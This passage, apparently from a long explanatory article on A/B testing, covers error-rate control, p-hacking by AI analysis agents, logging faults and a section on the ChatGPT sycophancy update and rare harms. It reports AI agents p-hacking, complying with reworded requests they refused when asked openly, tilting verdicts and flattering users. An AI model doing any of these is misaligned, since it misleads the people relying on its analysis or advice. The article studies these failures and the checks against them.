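Suppose the company accepts a rate of 5% and plans for 100 changes, each with a γ of 0.01. The first change has a threshold of 0.05%, so its bet must grow from $1 to $2,000. A change that enters after nine discoveries has a threshold of 0.5%, so its bet only has to reach $200. In a single experiment with a 5% error rate, $20 would be enough.

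Past discoveries can loosen the threshold because they make each new mistake a smaller share of all discoveries. If a useless change enters after nine discoveries and wins by luck, it makes up at most a tenth of the total. Its threshold is also ten times looser, so the two effects cancel, and each useless change adds at most α × γₐ to the false discovery rate. These amounts sum to no more than α.

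The budget makes it harder for later changes to win. In an endless stream of changes, the shares have to keep shrinking so that their sum stays below 1. If the rth change gets a share of 1/(r(r + 1)), the first change needs $40, while the hundredth needs about $20,000 even after nine discoveries. The company could start a new budget every quarter, but the 5% guarantee would then apply to each quarter separately.

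Sandoval and colleagues tried the method on data from Upworthy, a media site that tested headlines and images on its readers between 2013 and 2015. For each of 18 months, they combined all the tests into one continuous experiment, with an average of 634 changes a month and at most ten running at once. They simulated the clicks, setting each headline's click rate by dividing its historical rate by that of its original control and multiplying the result by a common control rate for the month. A headline left the experiment when it won or reached the number of views it had received in the original data. They ran the simulation 200 times for each month.

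The method's false discovery rate stayed below 5%, while versions without the correction had rates roughly ten times higher. The method found about 1,900 real effects over the 18 months, or about one for every six headlines. This was 12% more than a version that didn't use past discoveries to set thresholds, and within 30% of the number found by a method that was given the true effects.

The number of discoveries is probably higher than ordinary product changes would produce. The simulation treats each headline's historical click rate as its true rate, but some of those rates come from only about 1,000 views and are heavily affected by chance, so the simulation counts some random variation as real effects. Headlines can also change click rates far more than the 0.05% gains at YouTube. The result is therefore better evidence that the method limits false discoveries than that it would find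 many real ones in a mature product.

### When an AI helps analyse the test

Corrections for multiple comparisons work only if the company knows how many comparisons were made. *P-hacking* is picking the analysis that gives a significant result and reporting it as if it were the only one. An AI assistant can do this quickly, even if it makes no arithmetic errors.

In Meta's assistant for experiments, Daley and colleagues let the language model choose which procedures to run, while fixed code computes every number it reports. Another tool rejects a report if a section is empty or a table can't be traced to that code's output. These limits seem to make the assistant more accurate. When the team connected it to a question-and-answer forum, where no template applied, another language model judged its answers to be meaningfully less accurate.

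But fixed code can still be used to calculate the wrong comparison. In several sessions, the assistant suggested p-hacking techniques such as removing days with unfavourable results. Some employees asked for this kind of help. One asked whether any seven-day period gave a significant result, and another asked for valid reasons to exclude a date after noticing that the result would be significant without it.

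Removing even one day of data can produce many more false gains. If a change has no effect and the results of the seven days in its test are independent, the chance of a significant gain is 2.5%. That chance rises to about 7% if an analyst always drops the worst day and then runs an ordinary test. Among the 100 proposals, of which 10 work, this would produce about 6 false gains instead of 2.25, and about 41% of the winners would be false.

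Meta now audits completed sessions to check whether anyone searched across metrics or time periods for a significant result, excluded data after seeing the results, or extended a test after looking at the outcome. Staff may still search freely when looking for a fault. Daley and his co-authors don't report how many sessions the audit has flagged or whether these practices have become rarer. An audit of finished sessions may also come too late to affect a launch decision.

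Research on coding agents, AI systems that write and run code, suggests that the problem isn't specific to Meta. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result 54% to 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. A single analysis chosen in advance would have found one about 5% of the time. Asking for a compelling finding encourages agents to search for one, and economic data usually allow more choices of analysis than an A/B test does. But a product test with 50 metrics and 20 groups of users still allows 1,000 comparisons.

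Gunsilius and colleagues also propose a correction that uses the fact that a program can repeat its work:

1. The agent finishes its analysis and saves the code.
2. Researchers reset the agent and give it the same instructions with different random parts of the data.
3. They run the saved code on each part to see where the original analysis looks at least as favourable as it did at first.
4. They calculate λ, the agent's chance of choosing that analysis on favourable parts divided by its overall chance of choosing it.

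By Bayes' rule, the corrected p-value is λ times the reported one, where λ is how many times more likely the agent is to choose its analysis when the result looks good. If the agent reports 0.03 and λ is 2, the corrected value is 0.06, which is no longer significant at the 0.05 threshold. In simulations, this correction brought the rate of false results close to 5%.

Replaying an agent is useful because the agent's own account of its search can be wrong. GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search in data on immigration and support for welfare, but it was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant. Some agents also corrected their p-values for the number of analyses they had tried, but this didn't solve the problem because they had chosen which analyses to try after looking at the data. However, replaying an agent requires instructions that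 people wrote without seeing the data, so it wouldn't correct for the employees at Meta who kept asking new questions as results came in.

An AI's refusal to p-hack offers limited protection against false results. The documentation of *p-hacking-skills*, a research tool for measuring p-hacking, summarises a 2026 study by Asher, Malzahn and colleagues. The study covered 640 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex, using data from four published papers that had found no effect. Both agents refused when openly asked to produce significant results, but complied when the request was reworded as a search for an upper bound.

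An agent can also change the conclusion while barely changing the estimates. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) compared ordinary instructions with instructions to pick, among defensible analyses, the result closest to a hypothesis. The estimates barely changed, but Claude Code's verdicts did. Under the biased instructions, 12 of its 20 plans had no rule for deciding whether the data supported the hypothesis, and at least 10 of those 12 runs concluded that the data supported it. With ordinary instructions, only 2 of 9 runs without a rule reached that conclusion. These samples are small, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, hardly changed its verdicts. Even so, a company can remove much of an agent's freedom to choose the verdict by writing the launch rule before the test and having fixed code apply it.

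Missing data can also lead an AI assistant to give a convenient answer. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) included tasks that no one could complete because the data or code was unavailable, and the correct response was to say so. When the prompt pushed for a particular result, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell from 100% to 70%, and Codex's from 90% to 60%. An assistant that summarises A/B tests may have the same problem when part of a log is missing, so software should check that the data are complete before the assistant sees the request.

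### Groups of the wrong size

A test can be invalid even if everyone analyses it honestly. One earlier example was a test that should have split its users evenly but recorded 500,000 in the control group and only 495,000 in the treatment group. The split is 50.25% to 49.75%, which looks harmless. A *chi-square test* compares it with the expected 497,500 users in each group:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected = 2 × 2,500² / 497,500 ≈ 25.1

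If assignment were random and the records complete, a value this high would occur less than once in a million tests. The *sample ratio mismatch* is therefore a sign that either the new screen or the assignment is broken.

The missing users can create a false gain. Suppose the screen crashes before the app can record the visits of 5,000 people in the treatment group who wouldn't have bought anything that week, and has no effect on anyone else. Both groups have 25,000 buyers, but the treatment group's rate is 25,000 / 495,000 = 5.05%, compared with 25,000 / 500,000 = 5.00% in the control group. The screen seems to have raised the share of buyers by a relative 1%.

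Deleting 5,000 random users from the control group would make the sizes equal but would not bring back the missing people. The company has to discard the result, find the fault and run the test again. To avoid stopping too many sound tests, it can set a strict threshold for the check, such as a p-value of 0.001, which corresponds to a χ² of about 10.8. At 100 tests a week, it would then get about one false alarm every ten weeks.

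The check is much weaker in small tests. With a million users in total, it flags a difference in group size of about 3,300. With 2,000 users per group, the difference has to exceed about 200, so the check would usually miss a screen that locked out 5% of its users. Meta's assistant has to retrieve the platform's data-integrity checks with every request for results, which at least prevents employees from skipping them when a result looks good.

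### Changes that alter their own logs

The log can measure different things in the two groups even when they are the same size. The old start screen might record a purchase when the payment goes through, while the AI's new code records one when the user taps "buy". If 4% of payments fail, the new screen will seem to raise purchases by about 4%, a highly significant difference, even though sales haven't changed.

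Stricter significance thresholds and repeat tests don't remove this error, because it isn't due to chance and will appear every time. Testing many proposals makes the problem worse, because any that happen to inflate the logged numbers will be among the apparent winners. This can happen without anyone intending it, as with code that hides crashes.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 proposals truly raises purchases by 10%, while 1 in 100 contains a logging error that produces an apparent gain of the same size. About 10 out of every 11 such gains will be errors. A company should investigate an unusually large gain before accepting it, even if its p-value is tiny.

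Logging faults also occur without any change to the product. At Meta, one metric counted events twice on days when experiment versions rotated. The assistant found the cause in ten minutes by searching the underlying tables for the first day the figures did not match. Daley and colleagues say this would otherwise have taken a day.

For the start screen, the company can compare recorded purchases with the payments that reached its bank, which the AI's code can't alter. If a change needs new logging, the company can add it for both groups before the test starts and vary only the screen.

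## Harm that the metrics count as success

Even with enough users, groups of the right size and accurate logs, an A/B test can lead a company to approve a change that makes the product worse. This happens when the harm itself raises the target metric. A larger test or a stricter threshold would only make the company more certain that the metric rose.

### The Bing bug that raised revenue

Microsoft once ran a test on its search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave the treatment group very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People searched again when they didn't find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked useful beside such bad results.

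Bing's executives had set two main long-term goals, a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search, and many projects had incentives to raise these numbers. The bug was a great success if judged only by queries and revenue, but over time people would have moved to a competitor.

Kohavi and colleagues resolve the conflict by splitting the number of queries in a month into three factors:

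queries = users × (sessions / user) × (queries / session)

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The test's design sets the number of users in each group, so that number can't measure success. Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back. Queries per session should usually fall, because a good search engine helps people find answers sooner. But people who give up also make fewer queries, so a fall is good only if users found what they were looking for.

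Suppose people in the control group have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, and a ranking bug changes this to 9.7 sessions with 2.3 queries each in the treatment group. Queries per user rise by about 12%, but people visit 3% less often and have to search 15% more on each visit.

Sessions per user is therefore a better target metric than queries, but it is harder to improve, and a longer test hardly narrows its confidence interval. A team could see a significant rise in queries within days while the fall in sessions still looked like noise. Before accepting the rise in queries as a gain, the team should require evidence that sessions haven't fallen by more than a set margin.

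A company can also check a target metric before using it by calculating it for old versions of the product that everyone agrees were bad. If revenue rose when search was broken, revenue can't be the only target. The company whose app has the new start screen might find that hiding delivery costs until the last step once raised purchases. Counting only purchases that people didn't cancel or return would remove some of that false gain, although many returns arrive after a one-week test has ended.

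Bing also has automatic alerts for suspiciously high revenue. Kohavi describes one in the textbook *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that went off a few hours into the test of longer ad titles, although the revenue gain held up when Bing repeated the test. An alert like this would probably go off for a 30% rise in revenue, but not for a harmful change that raised it by 0.5%.

### The ChatGPT update that users liked

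Bing's users could tell that their search results were bad, but many ChatGPT users enjoyed the fault in an update that OpenAI released in April 2025. The update made GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot, more *sycophantic*, meaning it agreed with users and flattered them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

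OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, software rates them using several reward signals, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

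Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on questions in subjects such as maths and coding, and ran safety evaluations that focused mostly on malicious users. Staff experienced in designing model behaviour also spent time talking to it, which the company calls a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the evaluations required for a launch tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update despite these subjective impressions, citing the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

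The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Over the weekend, people complained publicly about the flattery. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the metrics in its A/B tests, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of feedback. If a model learns to get more approval, it will probably score better on a test that measures approval, whether it has become more helpful or more flattering. Adding more users to the A/B test wouldn't have fixed this weakness. The public complaints were more informative because they described what the model did, whereas a thumbs-down shows only that someone disliked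 a reply. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) mentions a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told that the idea had potential.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times, and four said that people who got the winning version in the A/B test were also more likely to come back daily. OpenAI's account doesn't confirm that result, though it says the company's A/B tests measure usage patterns, among other things. A spokesperson told the reporters that OpenAI pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. The confirmed facts show that users' approval misled the company, but not that return visits did.

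The rollback may not have removed all the flattery. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic. OpenAI returned users to the version from late March, which may have had a milder form of the same fault. An A/B test can't reveal a fault that both versions share, because it measures only the difference between them.

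OpenAI then changed its release process and committed to treating problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

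In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account of the same title, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) says he thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting A/B tests and automated evaluations overrule testers' vibe checks. This is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers find a model slightly off when nothing is wrong with it, and a company that stopped a launch every time they did might release very little.

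OpenAI's testers had noticed something about the model's behaviour that the A/B test didn't measure. They weren't predicting whether users would like the model, so product experts' poor record of predicting which changes will win an A/B test is a weak reason to dismiss what the testers noticed.

### What flattery does to people who ask for advice

The ChatGPT case doesn't show how much an overly agreeable model harms an ordinary user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first gave 11 AI models a total of 11,587 questions and statements. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

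The material included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these posters were, but the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. When the models took an explicit position on statements describing harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, they endorsed the action 47% of the time. The typical model took a position on only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so outright endorsements made up about a tenth of all replies. However, Cheng and colleagues found that people often interpret a neutral reply as agreement.

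They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person whom the Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, then read a reply that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. The table compares those who got sycophantic replies with those who didn't.

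| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or machine-like replies | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, with replies labelled as human or AI | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | +25% | −10% |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the letters written after non-sycophantic replies and 50% of those written after sycophantic replies.

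The flattered participants nevertheless rated the replies as 9% to 15% better. In the two experiments for which the paper gives percentages, they rated themselves 13% more likely to return with similar questions, and they trusted the model more. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it, but the reply still changed their judgement of the conflict about as much as one they believed a person had written.

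The comparison group got disapproval rather than a neutral reply, so some of the difference may come from people who became less sure of themselves after criticism. Some participants in the live chats may also have been in the right, in which case their greater confidence was justified. This is less of a problem for the imagined conflicts, because the community had judged the person to be wrong. The study also measured people's intentions shortly after they read the replies, not whether they later apologised.

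### Why ratings are a poor alarm

If people like a harmful behaviour, user ratings can rise as it becomes more common. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 60% of replies that take their side in a quarrel and to 40% of replies that don't. If users are in the right in half of their quarrels, an honest chatbot that sides with them only in those cases gets a thumbs-up on 50% of its replies. A flattering chatbot that takes the user's side in 90% of quarrels gets a thumbs-up on 58%, and the entire gain comes from telling people who were wrong that they were right.

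With 1,000 rated replies per version, that gain is more than three standard errors from zero. Using approval as a guardrail wouldn't help either. A non-inferiority test checks that approval hasn't fallen too far, so a chatbot that flatters people more passes more easily.

Bing's remedy might fail here as well. It relies on people returning less often to a product that serves them badly, but the participants in the study were more inclined to return to the model that flattered them. They often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair". Someone who searches for a train timetable knows whether the search engine found it, whereas someone who asks for advice about a quarrel usually can't compare the answer with an unbiased one. Repeat visits are therefore a good way to detect faults that users notice and dislike, but not faults that they mistake for good service.

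### When an AI searches for whatever raises the metric

A proposing system adds to the problem because it can try many ways of raising a metric, including ways that no engineer would have chosen. Suppose a proposal can raise the metric by being useful (B) or by a trick such as flattery (T), and the test measures only the total, m = B + T. Each point gained through a trick costs users c points of benefit. If B and T vary independently across proposals, follow bell curves centred on zero and have standard deviations σ_B and σ_T, then the expected benefit to users of a proposal with a measured gain of m is

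users' benefit = m × (σ_B² − cσ_T²) / (σ_B² + σ_T²)

The table shows what happens if the company picks the proposal with the highest gain, assuming c = 1 and no noise in the test. The larger standard deviation is 2 points and the smaller is 1.

| | Best of 10 proposals | Best of 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Measured gain | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Users' benefit if proposals differ mainly in usefulness | 2.1 | 3.4 |
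| Users' benefit if proposals differ mainly in tricks | −2.1 | −3.4 |

Testing more of an AI's proposed changes helps users more if the winning changes are useful and harms them more if the winners are tricks such as flattery, but the measured gain is the same in both cases. When a trick wins, the test overstates the change's value, as in the winner's curse, but repeating the test won't correct the error because flattery raises the metric again. Tricks may be more likely to win in a product that engineers have tuned for years, if they have already made most of the useful changes but avoided the tricks.

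YouTube's system can change more than one that only adjusts settings, because it can rewrite the reward that determines which videos count as good when the recommendation model is trained. Wang and colleagues describe a part of the system that analyses viewing logs for patterns, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer, and turns them into new rewards. Its stated objective is to find signals that predict engagement. There are on the order of 100 signals and combinations to consider, including watch time, retention and survey responses.

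If viewers engage more with videos that make them angry, a search for engagement could lead to a reward that favours those videos. The recommendation model would then apply that reward to every viewer it serves. Nothing in the published account indicates that this happened at YouTube, and including survey responses makes it less likely. But Wang and colleagues present the AI's ability to "redefine the business logic of success" as an advantage, so it matters who checks the new definition.

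People choose the live metrics used to decide whether to keep a new reward, and the AI can't redefine them. People also limit how much one metric may worsen in exchange for a gain in another. This protects viewers only if at least one of the metrics gets worse when viewers are worse off. The paper doesn't name YouTube's metrics, so outsiders can't check whether any of them meets that condition.

### Could A/B tests select for models that keep people hooked?

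Repeated A/B tests could make a chatbot good at keeping users coming back, even if nobody set out to do that. An update meant to change one behaviour often changes others too. If a company launches only the updates that raise return visits, it will keep the side effects that bring people back. Some of the changes it keeps will make the model more helpful, but others may make it agree too readily, end every answer with another question, or hide uncertainty that might have led the user to try a competitor.

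This selection by A/B tests is probably weak when updates come at the pace of human engineers. A yes-or-no decision about an update carries at most one bit of information. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and five bits are enough to pick one option out of 32. Training uses far more information. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that OpenAI trained updates to the model on millions of comparisons between slightly different answers. OpenAI also traces the sycophancy of the April update, which the A/B test failed to stop, to changes in training.

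An AI system that ran 100 live tests a week would make 5,200 decisions a year. If it kept one change in ten, each decision would carry a little under half a bit of information, or up to about 2,400 bits in total. Much of that would be noise or concern useful changes, but it would leave much more room for a gradual drift towards retention.

Events after April 2025 count against the strongest form of the argument, because they show that a company can act against a trait that users like. OpenAI reports that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default, reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. But a company may have to resist pressure from users to make such a change. When OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored it for paying subscribers and didn't retire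 it permanently until February 2026.

Higher retention alone isn't evidence of manipulation, since people also return to a chatbot that solves their problems. A company could check its past A/B tests by measuring flattery and accuracy in the versions that won and the versions that lost. If the winners flatter people more but are no more accurate, the tests are selecting for flattery rather than accuracy.

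### What other checks can add

Better metrics can help, as in the Bing case, where the company could split a misleading metric into parts that moved in different directions. But flattery may raise any chatbot metric based on what users do or like in the short run. OpenAI's first response to the April fault included a promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help if people come to regret bad advice, but it takes longer than a week, and some people never find out that the advice was bad.

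Survey questions can cover things that the log doesn't record. They shouldn't only be about whether the advice was good, because people think flattering advice is good. They could also cover whether users still think they were right, or whether they have apologised. In the live-chat experiment, willingness to repair fell by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.75. By the sample-size rule, a test with about 240 survey answers per group would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall that large, whereas the app needs 121,600 users per group to detect a 5% rise in buyers.

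A real update would probably differ less from the old version than the two chatbots in the experiment differed from each other. If its effect were a quarter as large as in the experiment, the company would need about 3,900 answers per group, which would mean asking about 78,000 people per group if 5% of users answered the survey. Those who answer may also differ from those who don't, and if the flattering version makes more people willing to answer, the comparison will be biased.

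The main advantage of experts over a survey or an automated evaluation is that they can notice a problem nobody thought to measure, as OpenAI's testers did. Their time is limited, so a company that tests 100 proposals a week might have them examine only the ten or so it is about to launch. The company should record the experts' concerns before showing them the A/B results, because a 5% gain can make a vague concern seem unimportant. Over time, the record would also show how often a model that felt slightly off turned out to be harmful.

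A *behavioural evaluation* gives the model a fixed set of situations and checks how it responds. The 2,000 Reddit posts could serve as the situations. If the current model affirms the poster in 51% of them, the evaluation has an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 4.5 percentage points, even without pairing the two models' answers to each post. The company can run it on every candidate before any user gets it. Other AI models can score the answers, as they did in the study, but people have to check a sample of the scores, because a sycophantic judge might miss sycophancy in the answers.

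OpenAI consulted 170 mental-health professionals in 2025 and more than 80 licensed experts since then. It used their advice to build an evaluation of whether a chatbot asks the right questions, recognises urgency and encourages people to get human help. Digital Trends also cites outside research that found improvements in later models. The non-profit lab Transluce, for example, found that GPT-5.6 Sol did less to feed possible delusions or make users overly dependent on it. These results are more convincing than OpenAI's own figures because the company didn't produce them, but success on a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour in every real conversation.

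An evaluation can become another metric for the proposing AI to exploit. If the experiment journal includes the questions and scores, the AI may find changes that improve the answers to those questions and little else. The company can reduce this risk by hiding some questions from the AI and replacing them regularly. Even then, a model that flatters or manipulates only a small group of vulnerable users could have good average scores.

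The company still needs a rule for cases where the checks disagree. If it adds the sycophancy score to a weighted total, a large enough rise in return visits can outweigh an increase in sycophancy, just as extra purchases can outweigh complaints in Kuaishou's scoring rule. A strict limit on sycophancy prevents this, but a company that enforces one may lose users to a more flattering competitor. Cheng and colleagues therefore doubt that the market will solve the problem, and suggest that regulators could require audits of a model's behaviour before release.

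## Rare harm and harm to small groups

A company can measure the right kind of harm and still miss it because it happens to very few people. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the app's users loses money to a dishonest seller in a given week, and the new start screen doubles that rate by showing more unfamiliar sellers. The treatment group of 500,000 then has about 100 victims instead of 50. If all 50 extra victims stop using the app, the share of users who return falls by 0.01 percentage points, about a tenth of a standard error. A guardrail on returning users would not detect so small a drop, so the company has to count the victims directly.

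### How many cases a test needs

For a rare yes-or-no outcome, the variance σ² is almost equal to the rate. If the rate doubles from 0.0001 to 0.0002, the average variance of the two groups is about 0.00015, so by the sample-size rule a test needs 16 × 0.00015 / 0.0001² = 240,000 users per group to detect the change. To detect a 10% rise from 0.0001, it needs 16 × 0.000105 / 0.00001², or about 17 million users per group.

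The number of cases matters more than the number of users. If r is the relative rise to be detected, the control group needs about

cases = 16 × (1 + r/2) / r²

however rare the harm is.

| Rise in harm | Cases needed in the control group | Users per group if 1 in 10,000 is harmed | Users per group if 1 in 100,000 is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 | 240,000 | 2.4 million |
| 50% | 80 | 800,000 | 8 million |
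| 20% | 440 | 4.4 million | 44 million |
| 10% | 1,680 | 17 million | 170 million |

With 500,000 of the app's users in each group, the expected number of cases in the control group is 50, and the test can reliably detect a rise of about 65% or more. It would usually miss a 10% rise, which would add 10 victims a week after a full launch. On a service with 100 million users, the same rise would add 1,000 victims a week.

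These figures assume that the company records every case. Many victims of a dishonest seller won't report the seller within a week, and some never will. If the company hears about only one case in ten, the test needs ten times as many users.

### When nobody in the test comes to harm

If a harm never occurs during the test, the company can still estimate an upper limit on how common it is. When each user has a probability p of being harmed, the probability that none of n users is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if a test of n users finds no cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*.

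*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that a new kind of operation had no complications because they hadn't seen any. For the app, if there are no cases among the 500,000 users in the treatment group, the true rate could still be as high as 6 per million, which would be 600 people on a service with 100 million users. If there are no cases after a small first release to 5,000 users, the limit is 600 per million, or 60,000 people.

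The upper limit isn't a forecast, however. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in later calculations to be cautious can backfire. Suppose the company launches 100 changes, each after a test in which none of 500,000 users was harmed. If it adds up the limits, it gets 600 users harmed per million. But 100 tests without a case are much stronger evidence than one. If the harms simply add up, the limit for all 100 changes combined is 6 per million.

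The paper recommends also using what is already known about the risk. A new button colour is less likely to cause fraud than a new way of choosing sellers, even if both tests found no cases.

### How common the warning signs are

Two AI companies have published rates for rare problems in conversations with their chatbots. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A conversation has severe potential for "reality distortion", for example, if the AI confirms a delusion or presents made-up information as fact. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress.

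| What the company counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Claude conversations with severe potential for distorting beliefs | 1 in 1,300 |
| Claude conversations with severe potential for distorting value judgements | 1 in 2,100 |
| Claude conversations with severe potential for distorting actions | 1 in 6,000 |
| Claude conversations with signs that the user is severely vulnerable | 1 in 300 |
| Weekly ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 1 in 1,400 |
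| ChatGPT messages with such signs | 1 in 10,000 |
| Weekly ChatGPT users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 1 in 670 |
| ChatGPT messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 1 in 2,000 |

Even a low rate can mean many people when a product has many users. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users, according to a report that Sharma and colleagues cite. About 0.07% of them, or 560,000 people, may have shown signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

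None of these figures is a count of people harmed by a chatbot. OpenAI's figures describe the state of the user, and many of these people would have been in distress even if they had never used ChatGPT. Anthropic's describe conversations that could do harm. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of regretted or otherwise misaligned actions in 0.018%. They consider these figures a likely lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

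### Rates per conversation and per user

A rate of 1 in 1,300 conversations could affect very different numbers of people. Suppose each user has ten conversations a week. If the problem occurs independently in each conversation, about 1 in 130 users has at least one bad conversation each week. If the same people have the problem in all ten of their conversations, only 1 in 1,300 users is affected, but much more severely. Sharma and colleagues analysed conversations without following users from one to the next, so their data can't show which case is closer to the truth.

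In OpenAI's figures for psychosis and mania in a single product, the rate per user is seven times the rate per message, because affected users show signs in only some of their messages. If the average user sends 70 messages a week, an affected user sends about ten with such signs.

In an A/B test, the company should usually count users rather than conversations, because it assigns users to the versions. The rate of harmful conversations can fall without anyone being better off. If a new version leads everyone to start 20% more conversations and the number of harmful ones stays the same, the rate falls by 17%.

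Counting conversations as if they were independent can also produce false alarms. If each affected user has ten bad conversations, the true standard error is about three times the one calculated under that assumption. A change with no effect would then give a significant result more than half the time.

### What classifier errors do to the comparison

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so companies have AI models flag the worrying ones. OpenAI points out that if a disease affects 1 in 10,000 people, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

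Suppose a classifier finds 90% of the users who are harmed and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Among a million users on the old version, 100 are harmed. The classifier flags 90 of them and about 1,000 unharmed users. If the new version harms twice as many users, the classifier flags 180 of them and the same number of unharmed users. The total number of flags rises by only 8%, from 1,090 to 1,180, even though the harm has doubled. The company now needs about 2.2 million users per group to detect the doubling, instead of 240,000.

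These errors dilute a real difference if the classifier makes them equally often in both groups. They can also create a false difference if the new version changes how the chatbot writes. Suppose a warmer tone raises the share of harmless conversations that the classifier flags from 0.10% to 0.11%. The treatment group then gets 100 extra flags per million users, while a real doubling of harm would produce 90.

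On a four-level severity scale, Anthropic's classifier was within one level of a human's rating more than 95% of the time. Rating a moderate case as severe counts as agreement by this measure, so the figure doesn't show how often that happens. Anthropic's summary of the research reports moderate potential for reality distortion in about 1 in 245 conversations. If the classifier rated 5% of those as severe, those errors would make up about a quarter of the severe cases it reported.

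A company can remove most false alarms by having people check the flagged conversations without knowing which version the user had. If the reviewers made no mistakes, the test could detect the doubling in this example with about 270,000 users per group, and reviewers would check only about 600 flagged users in total. This is a much better use of time than reading conversations at random, but staff would read some of the most private things people write, so the company should get permission and limit who has access. Reviewers also make mistakes. The clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

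A company can also count a milder problem that occurs more often. Sharma and colleagues found at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. If each user has one such conversation, a company needs about 19,000 users per group to detect a 10% rise, compared with 2.2 million to detect the same rise in severe reality distortion across all conversations. The common problem is useful as an early warning only if its rate rises and falls with that of the rare one. It might not, for example if a chatbot learns to give more balanced advice about quarrels but still confirms delusions.

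### How a higher average can hide losers

The start screen's 500 extra buyers may have hidden thousands of others whom it put off, and a rise in satisfaction can hide losers in the same way. Suppose 60% of the control group and 65% of the treatment group say they are satisfied. There are four kinds of user:

- a: satisfied with either version
- b: satisfied only with the new version
- c: satisfied only with the old version
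- d: satisfied with neither

The people in c are worse off with the new version. The control group shows that a + c = 60%, and the treatment group shows that a + b = 65%. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives b − c = 5%, so the people who are better off (b) outnumber those who are worse off (c) by 5% of all users, but the subtraction doesn't give the size of either group.

The share of losers can't be below zero, and zero fits the data if a is 60% and b is 5%. It also can't exceed 35%, because everyone in c is dissatisfied with the new version and only 35% of users are. The two extremes look like this:

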